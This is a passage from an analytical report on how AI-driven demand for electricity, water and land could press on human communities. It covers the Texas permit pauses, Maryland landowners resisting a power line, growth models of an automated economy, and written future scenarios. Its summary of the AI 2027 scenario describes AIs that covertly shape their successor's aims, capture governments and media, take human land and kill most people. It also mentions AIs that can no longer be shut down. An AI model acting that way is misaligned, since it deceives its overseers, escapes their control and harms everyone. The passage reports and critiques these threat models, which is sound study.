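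On 21 September, Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits. Some construction permits still went through until the environmental agency shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper. The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, after ERCOT finished collecting information about the effects on communities. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that 93% of 465 projects had responded.

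News reports that Texas had lifted its "freeze" were therefore only partly right, as National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that the pause on grid approvals had ended. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, and regulators planned to discuss them a week later. Abbott had meanwhile lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned on a promise to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws.

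The audit's clearest result so far may be that much of the demand was not ready to proceed. In September, ERCOT conditionally placed projects totalling 66 gigawatts in its top category and another 128 gigawatts in a second category. It excluded 302 gigawatts from the first group study. The regulator's chairman had said in June that much of the load would never come to Texas. Anyone who used the 474 gigawatts to judge how soon an enclave would come under pressure would have expected it far too early.

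The pause shows that a government can hold back AI infrastructure even in the country's fastest-growing data-centre market. But Texas residents got the pause because a governor facing re-election chose to order it, and they had no right to it. An enclave with no vote in Texas would have had even less influence.

### Whether Maryland landowners can refuse a power line

Expanding a grid can also require a community's land. The Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project is a proposed 67-mile transmission line through three rural counties north and west of Baltimore. Its cleared strip, 150 feet wide, would cover about 5 square kilometres, roughly the area of two 1-gigawatt data-centre sites. PJM chose a New Jersey company, PSEG, to build the line.

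Before Maryland's Public Service Commission can approve the line, PSEG has to survey the route for wetlands, rare species and archaeological remains. Many landowners refused to let the surveyors in. PSEG took about 300 of them to court, according to WYPR's *New application deadline sought for Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project* (2026). In June 2025 a federal judge gave it access to 117 properties, and courts later extended the order to hundreds more. WMAR-2 News' *Maryland landowners lose fight to block power line surveys on their properties* reports that PSEG has to give 24 hours' notice, which can be a note taped to the door.

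The landowners argue that PSEG should not have access to their land for surveys until the state has approved the Piedmont power line. An appeals court rejected this argument on 6 August 2026 because the state cannot approve the line without the surveys. In November, 60 landowners asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case (Condon, *Landowners petition U.S. Supreme Court in Piedmont power line case*). They say the lower courts let a private company onto their land based on a prediction that it had the power of eminent domain (compulsory purchase).

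PSEG does not yet have permission to build anything. The Maryland Public Service Commission's *Order on Revised Procedural Schedule* (2026) schedules hearings for May 2027 and sets a target of a decision 60 days after they end, around 20 July. PSEG had planned to have the line running by 1 June. The landowners' resistance is one reason for the delay, so they have made their land harder to take even though they have mostly lost in court.

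If the commission approves the line, an owner who still refuses to sell will probably face compulsory purchase. The commission can reject the line, but its decision might not be final. Pennsylvania's regulators rejected another PJM line, and a federal court overturned their decision, according to RTO Insider's *Maryland Public Service Commission (MD PSC)*.

Opponents call the line an extension cord for data centres in northern Virginia. PJM's own explanation partly supports them. Victoria's *Joanne Frederick Bought Back the Freeland Farm* summarises it as rising demand, driven mainly by data centres, and the closure of power plants, including two in Maryland. The Baltimore Banner adds electrification, such as the switch to electric cars and heating. None of these accounts gives data centres' share of the need as a percentage, and a single figure might not mean much. If the line is needed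 only because data centres and plant closures coincided, removing either would make it unnecessary.

PJM told the commission in June that Maryland still needs the line for a reliable supply. Maryland residents, including the landowners, use the same grid and would therefore get some of the benefit. This makes the case for compulsion stronger than it would be if the line served only people elsewhere. For the same reason, an enclave that relied on outside electricity would find it harder to refuse a line across its land.

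### Who could say no

The people affected had very different powers in these cases, and holding land did not give them a veto over the whole problem in any of them.

| Case | Who could stop or limit it | What the people affected could do themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Truckee River | Local governments for buildings, the state for new water rights | Ban data centres on the reservation and contest new water rights |
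| PJM prices | PJM and federal regulators, by changing the rules | Use less electricity, generate their own or lobby |
| Ireland | The national government and its regulator | Vote for different rules |
| Texas | The governor and the state's regulators | Vote, and oppose projects locally |
| Maryland line | The state commission, subject to the courts | Refuse to sell, delay the surveys and testify |

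Ireland is the only case in which the community and the authority that controls access to the grid are largely the same. The Pyramid Lake Paiute have their own government, but it governs the downstream end of the river, and the water is diverted upstream. PJM's customers are in the weakest position. A landowner can at least make a surveyor go to court, but no one needs the customers' consent to raise their bills.

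A seat on the body that manages the river or grid could be worth more to an enclave than extra land. If the enclave cannot get a seat, a treaty could guarantee a minimum flow of water or a maximum price for electricity. Breaking that guarantee would need to carry a penalty that outsiders would notice.

### What physical independence would take

An enclave could instead try to need nothing from outside. In the earlier example, a million people used an average of 0.7 gigawatts, which solar panels on about 70 square kilometres could supply. They would need about 10 gigawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night. For a week with almost no sun, they would need nearly 120 gigawatt-hours, or generators and stored fuel. A connection to a larger grid is valuable because other places usually have power to spare when the enclave does not.

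Drinking water is a smaller problem for an enclave on the coast. At 150 litres per person per day and 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, desalinating seawater for a million people would use only about 0.02 gigawatts. Farming is much harder, because covering the enclave's 2,000 square kilometres of cropland with half a metre of desalinated water each year would take 0.4 gigawatts, more than half of what its people use for everything else. An inland enclave would need a river whose source it controlled, or an aquifer that nobody outside could pump.

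The Pyramid Lake Paiute could in principle get drinking water elsewhere, but no treatment plant could replace the river for the cui-ui. An enclave with its own power grid would still need spare parts. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of transformers and gas turbines have tightened, partly because of demand from data centres. Whenever a transformer failed, the enclave would have to compete with data centres for a replacement.

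Partial independence may be a better aim. An enclave that could run its pumps, hospitals and refrigerators for a few months without outside power would still want a grid connection, but it could refuse a bad offer while it looked for another supplier. Threatening to cut off its electricity would then be much less effective.

### Local shortages and global scarcity

These cases show that demand for water and electricity can rise in one place faster than people can build plants and lines or officials can change the rules. Because supplies of both are mostly local, we can't judge from these cases whether the world is running out of either for people.

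High prices also don't show whether a shortage is temporary or permanent, and four auctions are too few to tell. If PJM's prices fall once companies have had time to build enough power plants, the cause was a bottleneck. Prices that stayed high for decades, and rose in other regions too, would be much better evidence that the AI economy was outbidding people for something in limited supply. The IEA finds that higher demand need not raise electricity prices if governments and companies make the right investments, although data centres make this harder because they are large, clustered and quick to grow.

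As on the reservations, disputes get most of the attention, since a grid that supplied a data centre without trouble would seldom make the news. But the IEA expects electricity use to double by 2030 across all data centres and triple at AI-focused ones, so places without such disputes today could have them within a few years.

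## Growth models of how soon demand would reach human-held land

When demand would reach enclaves that developers now ignore depends on how many times data centres' electricity use has to double first and how long each doubling takes. The IEA expects the next doubling to take about five years. Researchers calculate that a fully automated economy could double every year or two, and some expect growth to speed up from there.

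### The next five years

In its central projection, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to grow from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of the world total. At that rate, use doubles every 5.2 years. Use by AI-focused data centres triples over the same period, doubling every 3.2 years. Solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre would need about 11,000 square kilometres, roughly half the area of Wales, to supply all the data centres of 2030.

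Many companies would like to build faster than this, but they have to wait for equipment and grid connections.

| What a developer or supplier needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| A new chip factory | About 2 years |
| A transformer, which changes the voltage of electricity | 2 to 3 years |
| A gas turbine | About 5 years |
| A grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places |

A data centre can be running within two to three years, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, so the building may be ready long before its electricity supply. Developers who install gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection have to wait for the turbines, orders for which rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity that companies plan to build by 2030.

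Chip supply also limits growth. AI servers need a lot of very fast memory, and the IEA expects the current shortage to last at least until the end of 2027. Analysts estimate that until then manufacturers can make enough for about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year, which is roughly what the central projection requires, so more money or electricity would not speed up growth much in the next year or two. Growth also depends on investors, because the projection implies spending $3.9 trillion on data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than AI companies can fund themselves.

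Most of these delays are temporary. The IEA thinks consumption could rise faster after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded, but it also describes a case in which disappointing profits and local opposition slow growth. A five-year doubling time is a reasonable estimate for this decade but becomes increasingly uncertain after that.

### How fast a machine economy could copy itself

If machines could do all physical work, they could build the power stations, transformers and chip factories that are now in short supply. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculated how fast such an economy could grow using today's production methods. The calculation goes roughly like this:

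1. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A car factory, for example, buys steel, and a steelworks buys ore and electricity. Binder used the tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries.
2. Other government data show how many buildings and machines each industry needs, and how fast they wear out.
3. Binder replaced all the workers with robots and computers and added what these would cost.
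4. He then looked for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if all output went into building more of the same economy.

With only one industry, the growth rate would be:

growth rate = (1 − materials − wear) ÷ capital

If each dollar of yearly output uses 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacement parts, 45 cents is left for expansion. If producing that dollar also requires 70 cents' worth of buildings and machines, the economy grows at 0.45 ÷ 0.70, or 0.64 a year. The doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or 1.1 years.

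The full version solves the same problem for every industry at once:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the output of each industry, A is the materials each industry needs, D is its replacement of worn-out equipment, and K is its buildings and machines. The solution is the largest growth rate, g, that some mix of industries can sustain. In that mix, construction rises from about 5% of output today to 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%.

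Binder then added complications one at a time. The table shows his growth rates converted to doubling times in months, for plants staffed around the clock, as in wartime, and for plants that never stop.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Wartime staffing | No downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
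| Mining and drilling need twice as much capital | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The two ends of Binder's range, 9 months and 2.2 years, rest on quite different assumptions. Doubling in 9 months requires every machine to run nonstop and no output to go to people. The 2.2-year figure allows for some maintenance and a fair amount of consumption, so it seems a better guide to an economy that still supports people.

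Robots are a small part of the cost. A robot body that costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in six weeks. Binder later wrote, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. His original results show a larger effect. At today's working hours, such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, which is still very fast by historical standards.

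### Ore, energy and building time

Copper would become harder to mine as such an economy grew, but manufacturers could replace much of it with aluminium, which is abundant. The ore that miners use has already fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and halving the grade means digging up twice as much rock. Binder estimates that an economy five times the present size would have to use ore with about 0.25% copper, and that mining each tonne of copper would take twice as much capital. At ten times the present size, miners would be close to the point where copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take a hundred times as much energy or more.

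Mining is such a small part of the economy that its rising costs hardly affect total growth. Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower a growth rate of 0.79 by about 0.02. A good copper deposit in an enclave might still be in great demand, because a mineral can be too cheap to slow the whole economy while the best remaining ore is worth a fortune to its owner.

Oil is a bigger problem. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain, and that building an economy five times as large would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. A fast-growing economy would therefore have to turn to nuclear power or renewables fairly early, and solar power needs sunlit land, which an otherwise poor enclave may have.

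This switch would slow growth more than the table shows. The table accounts for costlier energy only by doubling the capital that mining and drilling need. When Binder models a grid powered by solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030, the doubling time rises from 11 months to about 18, before counting construction delays and consumption. If those slow a solar economy in the same proportion as in the table, it would double about every 3.4 years. Four hours of storage also would not last through a night. An economy powered by solar panels on the ground is therefore unlikely to grow at the fastest rates unless panels and batteries become much cheaper.

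Construction delays matter because materials in a half-built factory produce nothing. In an economy that could otherwise double in ten months, a two-year building project forgoes more than one doubling of what its materials could have produced elsewhere. Binder assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six for buildings. That is optimistic but not absurd, since Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. With a two-year delay for buildings and about a month for equipment, the doubling time rises to around 17 months. Developers now wait five to ten years for a grid connection, but most of that time is not spent on construction, and robots would not necessarily shorten it.

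All these rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, but today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled the shift from one mix to the other, sector by sector. In this model, with half of output reinvested and a construction delay of six months, energy production takes 4.3 years to double after full automation and 2.3 years to double again. Energy production grows slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital.

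Binder's assumption of fixed technology could also make his estimates too low. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he points out that companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive and people had to be present. Factories designed for machines could do without much of what today's factories contain.

### Whether later doublings would be faster

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought reaches a similar figure for the start of the process but expects growth to accelerate. Its two rough estimates put the first doubling of self-reproducing robots at about a year.

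The first estimate compares what factories produce with what they cost. Each year, US manufacturing produces goods worth about half the value of its buildings and equipment, so it would take around two years to reproduce them. Forethought thinks very capable AI managers could make the same equipment two to four times as productive, which would cut this to a year or less.

The second estimate is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. If a robot costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that quickly would require building whole new factories within weeks, at great expense, so Forethought raises the estimate to one or two years. It then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the expensive engineers and managers who now help make robots.

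After that, production gets cheaper with practice. In many industries, costs fall by half after output doubles a certain number of times. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. It bases its upper limit for the growth rate on biology, where rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days.

Acceleration would leave very little time to react. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. However many doublings followed, they would all fit within six years of the start. In practice, something would stop the process first, but most of the growth would come at the end.

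Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. The main text says the first doubling would take on the order of a year, while an appendix concludes that it would take "a few years". The animal examples show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but an economy would also have to build things like chip factories, which animals do not. Forethought acknowledges that if any essential part of the economy, such as power stations, improved slowly, it would hold back the rest.

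### From doublings to land

Data centres used an average of 55 gigawatts in 2025, which would take about 5,500 square kilometres of solar farms to supply. The world has about 149 million square kilometres of land. The solar farms would have to grow 271-fold to cover 1% of it, which is about 8 doublings, and would cover 10% after about 11.4 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time to 1% of land | Time to 10% of land | When the clock starts |
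|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 years (the IEA's pace to 2030, continued) | 42 years | 59 years | 2025 |
| 2.2 years | 18 years | 25 years | Full automation |
| 1.2 years | 10 years | 14 years | Full automation |
| 9 months | 6 years | 9 years | Full automation |

The three faster rates do not apply until machines can do all the work needed to reproduce the economy, and nobody knows when they will. If that happens in 2040 and data centres keep to the IEA's pace until then, they will have completed about three of the eight doublings. If the next two doublings then took 6.6 years in total, as in Binder's model of the transition, and the rest took 1.2 years each, solar farms for AI would cover 1% of the world's land in about 2050. Without full automation, they would reach 1% in 2067 at the IEA's pace.

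The table also assumes that AI's power use grows as fast as the economy and that all the power comes from solar farms on land. Neither has to be true. Data centres now get much of their electricity from gas, coal and nuclear plants, and developers could put panels on roofs or at sea. On the other hand, AI-focused facilities are growing faster than the rest. If they kept tripling every five years, they alone would need 1% of the land in about 31 years.

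The times in the fast rows are probably too long because they start from data centres, whereas Binder's model describes a whole industrial economy, with steelworks, mines and robot factories that all need power. Generating the world's current electricity would take about 370,000 square kilometres of solar farms. That area would reach 1% of the land after two doublings and 10% after 5.3. If growth starts slowly, as in Binder's transition model, and each doubling then takes 1.2 to 2.2 years, the machine economy would reach 1% about 7 years after full automation and 10% after 11 to 14 years.

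How soon demand would reach human-held land depends heavily on whether the count includes only the computers or also the industry that builds and serves them. For a fully automated economy, the wider count seems more sensible, because losing land to a steelworks would be as bad for an enclave as losing it to a data center.

### Why waste heat limits some kinds of power sooner than others

Heat limits growth on Earth, as land does. Nearly all the energy people or machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, treats this as the hardest of the planet's limits to engineer around.

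A warmer object radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature:

power radiated = constant × T⁴

Extra heat warms the Earth until the planet radiates that much more heat into space. More efficient computers can do more work with each unit of energy, but that energy still becomes heat.

*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) puts the current warming from heat released by human energy use at about 0.012°C, roughly a hundredth of the warming from greenhouse gases. At that ratio, warming the planet by 1°C would take about 80 times as much energy, or a little over six doublings. Those doublings would take around 220 years at 2% growth a year, the recent rate according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018), but only 14 years if energy use doubled every 2.2 years.

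*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) uses a much more extreme limit, the point at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C. People would die long before that. A limit that matters to an enclave has to be a few degrees of warming at most, and somebody would have to enforce it, because machines might tolerate a hotter planet than people could.

Waste heat restricts nuclear power sooner than solar. A nuclear plant releases energy that would otherwise stay in its fuel, and typically produces about 30 units of heat in total for every 10 units of electricity. Satellites that beamed solar power down from orbit would also add heat, because most of that sunlight would otherwise miss the Earth. A solar farm on the ground uses sunlight that was arriving anyway. Much of that light would have warmed the soil, and the panels move some of the heat to wherever people or machines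 use the electricity.

Ground solar can also add some heat, because panels are darker than many of the surfaces they cover. Suppose a desert receives 200 watts per square metre and reflects 35% of it, and a quarter of the ground is then covered with panels that reflect only 10%. The area absorbs an extra 12.5 watts per square metre and produces 10 watts of electricity. This is less than half the heat from a nuclear plant with the same output, but no better than power beamed from space with small losses. On dark soil or forest, the extra heat could be close to zero.

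Nuclear power needs little land, so an economy that ran on it could leave an enclave's fields alone while growing large enough to heat the whole planet. Solar power adds less heat but needs far more space. At 10 watts per square metre, solar farms producing 80 times today's energy use would cover an area about equal to all the land on Earth. An economy that relied on solar would therefore run out of land before waste heat became a serious problem, unless it moved some of its industry into space.

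### Reasons growth could be slower

AI's total energy consumption has kept rising even as computing has become more efficient. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But cheaper AI attracts more use, and newer applications need far more energy. An AI agent that plans and carries out a long task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

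Even a large gain in efficiency delays demand for land by only a fixed number of doublings. If data centres suddenly needed a tenth of the power for the same work, and demand for that work grew as before, they would need any given area of land 3.3 doublings later. That delay is 17 years at the IEA's pace but only 4 years if the economy doubles every 1.2 years. Solar panels that produced twice as much power per square metre would add a delay of one doubling.

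Demand could also run out. Kauf (2026), in *Powering the Digital Economy*, notes that the electricity data centres already use could generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read. Growth therefore depends on uses that do not need a human reader, such as agents, and these may be less profitable than investors hope. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a rich American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But that is only a little over three doublings, and growth beyond it would have to come from new luxuries, military competition or machines' own demand for more machines.

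The IEA itself estimates a far smaller economic effect from AI. It calculates that AI-driven growth would raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, partly because the gains would come mostly in office work and rich countries. This does not contradict Binder's arithmetic, since the IEA assumes that AI makes people more productive at some tasks, while Binder assumes that people are no longer needed to produce physical goods.

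Incomplete automation is probably the strongest reason for doubt. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task and production could grow 20-fold before workers became scarce. This assumes that displaced workers could all do the remaining work, which is unlikely if it needs years of training. A 20-fold limit would stop solar farms at less than 0.1% of the world's land if growth started from data centres alone, and at about 5% if it started from all electricity use. Binder thinks that engineers would have automated the last tasks before production reached that limit, but that is a forecast about technology, which his tables cannot support.

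Governments could also refuse permission. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents blocked or delayed 20 American data-centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion. Binder and Shulman expect regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would become much richer than those that did not. Shulman compares such a place to Dubai, which grew quickly by making it easy to build. A self-governing enclave could be tempted to allow the robots itself, or come under pressure because its neighbour had.

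Economists can model some of these limits. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets users add costs for expanding too quickly, limits on energy and a fixed supply of land or natural resources, and see how each affects growth. Its results still depend on the numbers users choose. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, since the calculations make it hard to rule out very fast growth on physical grounds but do not show that companies and governments would choose it.

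### Why good sites come under pressure first

Demand could reach an enclave before solar farms cover 1% of the world, because developers will want flat, sunny ground near a strong grid long before they want the average hectare. Suppose they ranked all the world's land from best to worst and built on it in that order, starting from the 5,500 square kilometres that would have supplied data centres in 2025.

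| Enclave's land is in the best | Doublings until developers have filled that group | Time at the IEA's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.4 | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 25 years |
| 1% | 8.1 | 42 years |
| 10% | 11.4 | 59 years |

Real developers are less orderly than this, and much of their power will come from other sources. Still, an enclave beside a large substation could face serious offers within a decade, even if AI never grows faster than the IEA expects. One in a remote desert might have half a century before such offers arrive, or much less after full automation. A new transmission line could also move an enclave up the ranking from the best 10% to the best 0.1%, which would bring the pressure forward by about 34 years at the IEA's pace.

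Land prices would rise well before solar developers needed the land. At a 5% return, a hectare that earns $400 a year as farmland is worth $8,000. If the same hectare could earn $3,000 a year as a solar site, and buyers were certain that a developer would want it in 42 years, they would pay about $14,700 today. If they were certain that the developer would want it in 18 years, they would pay almost $30,000. Real buyers would be much less certain and would pay less, but the owner could still face higher land taxes and tempting offers decades before any developer needed the land.

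The amount of empty land is a poor warning sign when demand keeps doubling. If solar farms doubled their area every 1.2 years, they would go from covering 1% of the world's land to 10% in four years. They would still cover only 5% 1.2 years before reaching 10%, and most places would look much as they always did. Landowners in Maryland have already spent more than a year in court over surveys for a single power line, so an enclave that waited for visible pressure before negotiating a treaty might not have time to finish.

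## Scenarios and arguments about whether an AI economy would spare the Earth's surface

Growth models can estimate when an automated economy would run out of unused land, but not whether it would then take the land people live on. That depends on who decides and what they want, and most of the work on that question is written scenarios and philosophical arguments. Space is important to both because it has far more sunlight and metal than the Earth, so an AI economy could in principle get nearly everything it wanted without touching an enclave.

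### A robot economy that runs out of room

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell a year-by-year story with two endings. In the "race" ending, American and Chinese developers build superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) without being able to check what it wants. The robots then spread in stages:

1. In 2028, both countries create special economic zones, where AI plans production and governments waive most regulations. By the end of the year, factories there make a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity.
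2. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want everyone to flourish. But the old AIs proposed the deal and designed the new system, so it has their aims. As the zones fill up, governments create more around the world.
3. By early 2030, robots and factories have filled all the zones and large parts of the ocean. Only human-controlled areas are left. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into them, because trillions of dollars are at stake and it has captured governments and the media.
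4. For about three months, it builds around people and covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it finds people too much of an impediment and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Consensus-1 has official permission for everything it does until the last step. An enclave's government could likewise sign away its land on the advice of an AI it trusted.

The scenario's dates are hard to reconcile with its growth rates. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the zones' doubling time in 2028 at about a year, or less with trade. They also say that economic growth becomes about 30 times faster over a few years, which would shorten today's 20-year doubling time to about eight months. If the robots already used as much electricity by the end of 2028 as the whole world does now, all of it from solar panels, covering a tenth of the ocean with panels by early 2030 would take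 another 6.6 doublings of little more than two months each. Kokotajlo and colleagues do think that doubling times of weeks are eventually possible. At eight months per doubling, the robots would cover that much ocean in 2033, a delay that hardly changes the scenario's outcome.

### Three kinds of territory

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a future that several of the same writers would much prefer. The project calls its Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the writers give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance.

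In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development and to inspect each other's data centres. Companies stop making AI more capable in 2035, when it matches top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. By 2036, the world has three kinds of territory:

- industrial zones, such as a giant strip mine beside a city-sized factory with no people in it
- "arcologies", which are tall complexes of homes and shops surrounded by nature, with good weather and beaches nearby
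- historic and nature preserves, which make up the other 99% of the world

The preserves include Paris and New York as well as Yosemite, and they look much as they did in 2025, with more tourists. They resemble places where people have kept industry out more than they resemble today's nature reserves. If "the world" means its land area, the other 1% is about 1.5 million square kilometres, slightly smaller than Mongolia.

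That seems too small for the economy in the project's model, where world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. If electricity use grew as much and all of it came from solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre, the farms would cover half the world's land. Nuclear plants would need far less room, but their waste heat would warm the planet by more than 1°C. These figures are upper limits, because output can grow faster than energy use, but they show how much Plan A relies on another premise, that robots move most industry into space.

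### Why people survive in only one of them

In both scenarios, the Earth is the same size and robots go into space. In *AI 2027*, satellites ring the Sun by 2035, five years after most people have died. So the amount of available space can't explain the difference between the scenarios.

Both scenarios also have special economic zones. In *AI 2027*, governments create new ones whenever the old ones fill up. In Plan A, an international agreement confines AI-driven growth to zones that all parties monitor, and countries use tradable permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year.

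The main reason for this agreement is military. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that if the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the American economy would be nine times larger relative to China's after ten years, and the United States could crush China. Monitoring would also help to catch anyone making biological weapons. He calls keeping enormous factories out of people's backyards a bonus. Much of the preserves' protection would thus depend on the two powers' fear of each other, and the two could enlarge the zones if both wanted more room. Other countries would share in the benefits but have no real vote, and an enclave would presumably be in the same position.

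Alexander also says the biggest risk of moving too slowly under Plan A is that the agreement collapses. He points out that nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. People in an enclave would want their land protected for much longer than any of these agreements lasted.

Hamamoto (2026) notes in *What Is AI 2040?* that around 2040 people hand over so many institutions and machines to AIs that they can no longer shut the AIs down. From then on, the preserves are safe only if the AIs want to keep them. *AI 2027* also includes a treaty, but AIs with the wrong aims write it. The AIs' aims therefore decide the outcome in both scenarios. Plan A's treaty matters because it gives researchers about ten years to get those aims right. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments followed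 Plan A.

### Who would keep the preserves

*AI 2040* says little about how the 99% becomes protected. A July 2026 critique, *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, points out that only about 18% of land is in conservation areas today and governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. It considers two ways the preserves might come about.

People might leave for arcologies because they offer the best life on a limited income. Much of the world would then turn wild, but it would not be preserved, because old buildings rot without repairs and even a place like Yosemite needs people to maintain its paths and monitor its wildlife.

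Alternatively, governments might negotiate which places to preserve. According to the critique, no existing organisation could run such a programme, and somebody would have to decide whose neighbourhood becomes a warehouse. If the market decided, the richest communities would probably be the ones to keep their surroundings. AI probably could not manage the preserves well either, according to the critique, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and undigitised, and some communities would resist giving it to outsiders.

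Paying to protect the Earth's surface is probably the easiest part of sparing it. The US National Park Service spends very roughly $3 billion a year on 344,000 square kilometres. At that rate, looking after 99% of the world's land would cost about $1.3 trillion a year, or 1% of today's world output. In an economy 200 times as large, the same sum would be 0.005% of output. Someone would still need the authority to spend the money and a reason to keep spending it.

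Commenters on the critique were less worried. One argued that places where people live already resemble preserves, since zoning laws limit how fast they can change. Another thought that advanced AI would need at most 1% of the planet's surface while humans still made the decisions, and probably between a tenth and a ten-thousandth of that. The lowest figure, about 510 square kilometres, looks too low, because solar farms for the data centres of 2025 would already need more than ten times as much. The 1% maximum is around 5 million square kilometres, which leaves room for several doublings.

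The critique's hardest question is what happens to people who refuse to sell. In *AI 2040*, someone's relative gets a huge sum for land in an industrial zone, but this example of a willing sale doesn't show whether a refusal would move the zone elsewhere or lead to compulsory purchase.

Income would affect who could afford to refuse an offer for their land. Hamamoto reports that every American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035. People outside the United States receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, which the writers call a concession to political reality. According to a footnote, land becomes more expensive while most goods get cheaper. An American family could easily turn down an offer for its farm. A family in a poor country would face the same rising land prices with less than a hundredth of the dividend by 2035, so industrial zones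 might end up disproportionately on poor people's land without anyone planning it.

### What a detailed story can test

These gaps are easy to see because *Plan A* is so specific. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A* that a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has ever worked through it as a concrete scenario. A vaguer proposal to "protect the Earth's surface" would not have raised the question of who repairs the roofs in Paris.

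The same method can expose the assumptions in *AI 2027*, a more pessimistic story. Its robots need people's land in 2030 only if growth is extremely fast, governments approve nearly every new zone, and the AIs care almost nothing for people. Slower growth alone would delay that ending, but AIs with different aims could prevent it.

A consistent story can still be unlikely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. The chance of the final outcome could be higher, because other routes might lead to it, or lower, because the 80% estimate might be too high. Adding detail makes a story easier to check and often more convincing, but less likely to come true exactly as written.

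Kokotajlo and colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got feedback from over 100 people for *AI 2027*. This probably helped them find implausible steps, but it could not show how often superintelligent systems leave people alone, since nobody has observed any. They compare their forecasting to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In *AI 2040*, they also moved the year in which AI research would become fully automated if nobody intervened from 2027 to 2030.

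### The case that industry would leave the Earth

In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman gives reasons for industry to leave the Earth even if no one cares about preserves. The Earth can only get rid of so much waste heat, and computer chips have little need to be here. They could orbit the Sun, where energy is plentiful, and send back research results as light as a drug design. He estimates that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times the Earth's solar energy and capacity to get rid of heat. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives a similar figure, a billionfold, and warns that a country or company that seized these resources first could outgrow and dominate all the others.

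Heat might not push industry off the planet soon enough to help an enclave, however. Shulman suggests that the Earth could sustain an economy that captured 5% to 10% of the sunlight reaching it, or about a million watts per person. Even 5% is 10,000 trillion watts. Solar farms producing 10 watts per square metre could not supply that much even if they covered all the land and sea. Tightly packed panels producing 80 watts per square metre would need an area equal to about 84% of the world's land. The panels could float on the ocean instead, but an economy that stayed on the Earth until it reached the heat limit would first need a very large part of the surface.

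Moving out earlier would require cheap launches. Energy is a minor obstacle, since lifting one kilogram free of the Earth's gravity takes about 17 kilowatt-hours, less than a dollar's worth of electricity. Launches cost far more because rockets are complicated, use most of their fuel to lift other fuel, and until recently flew only once.

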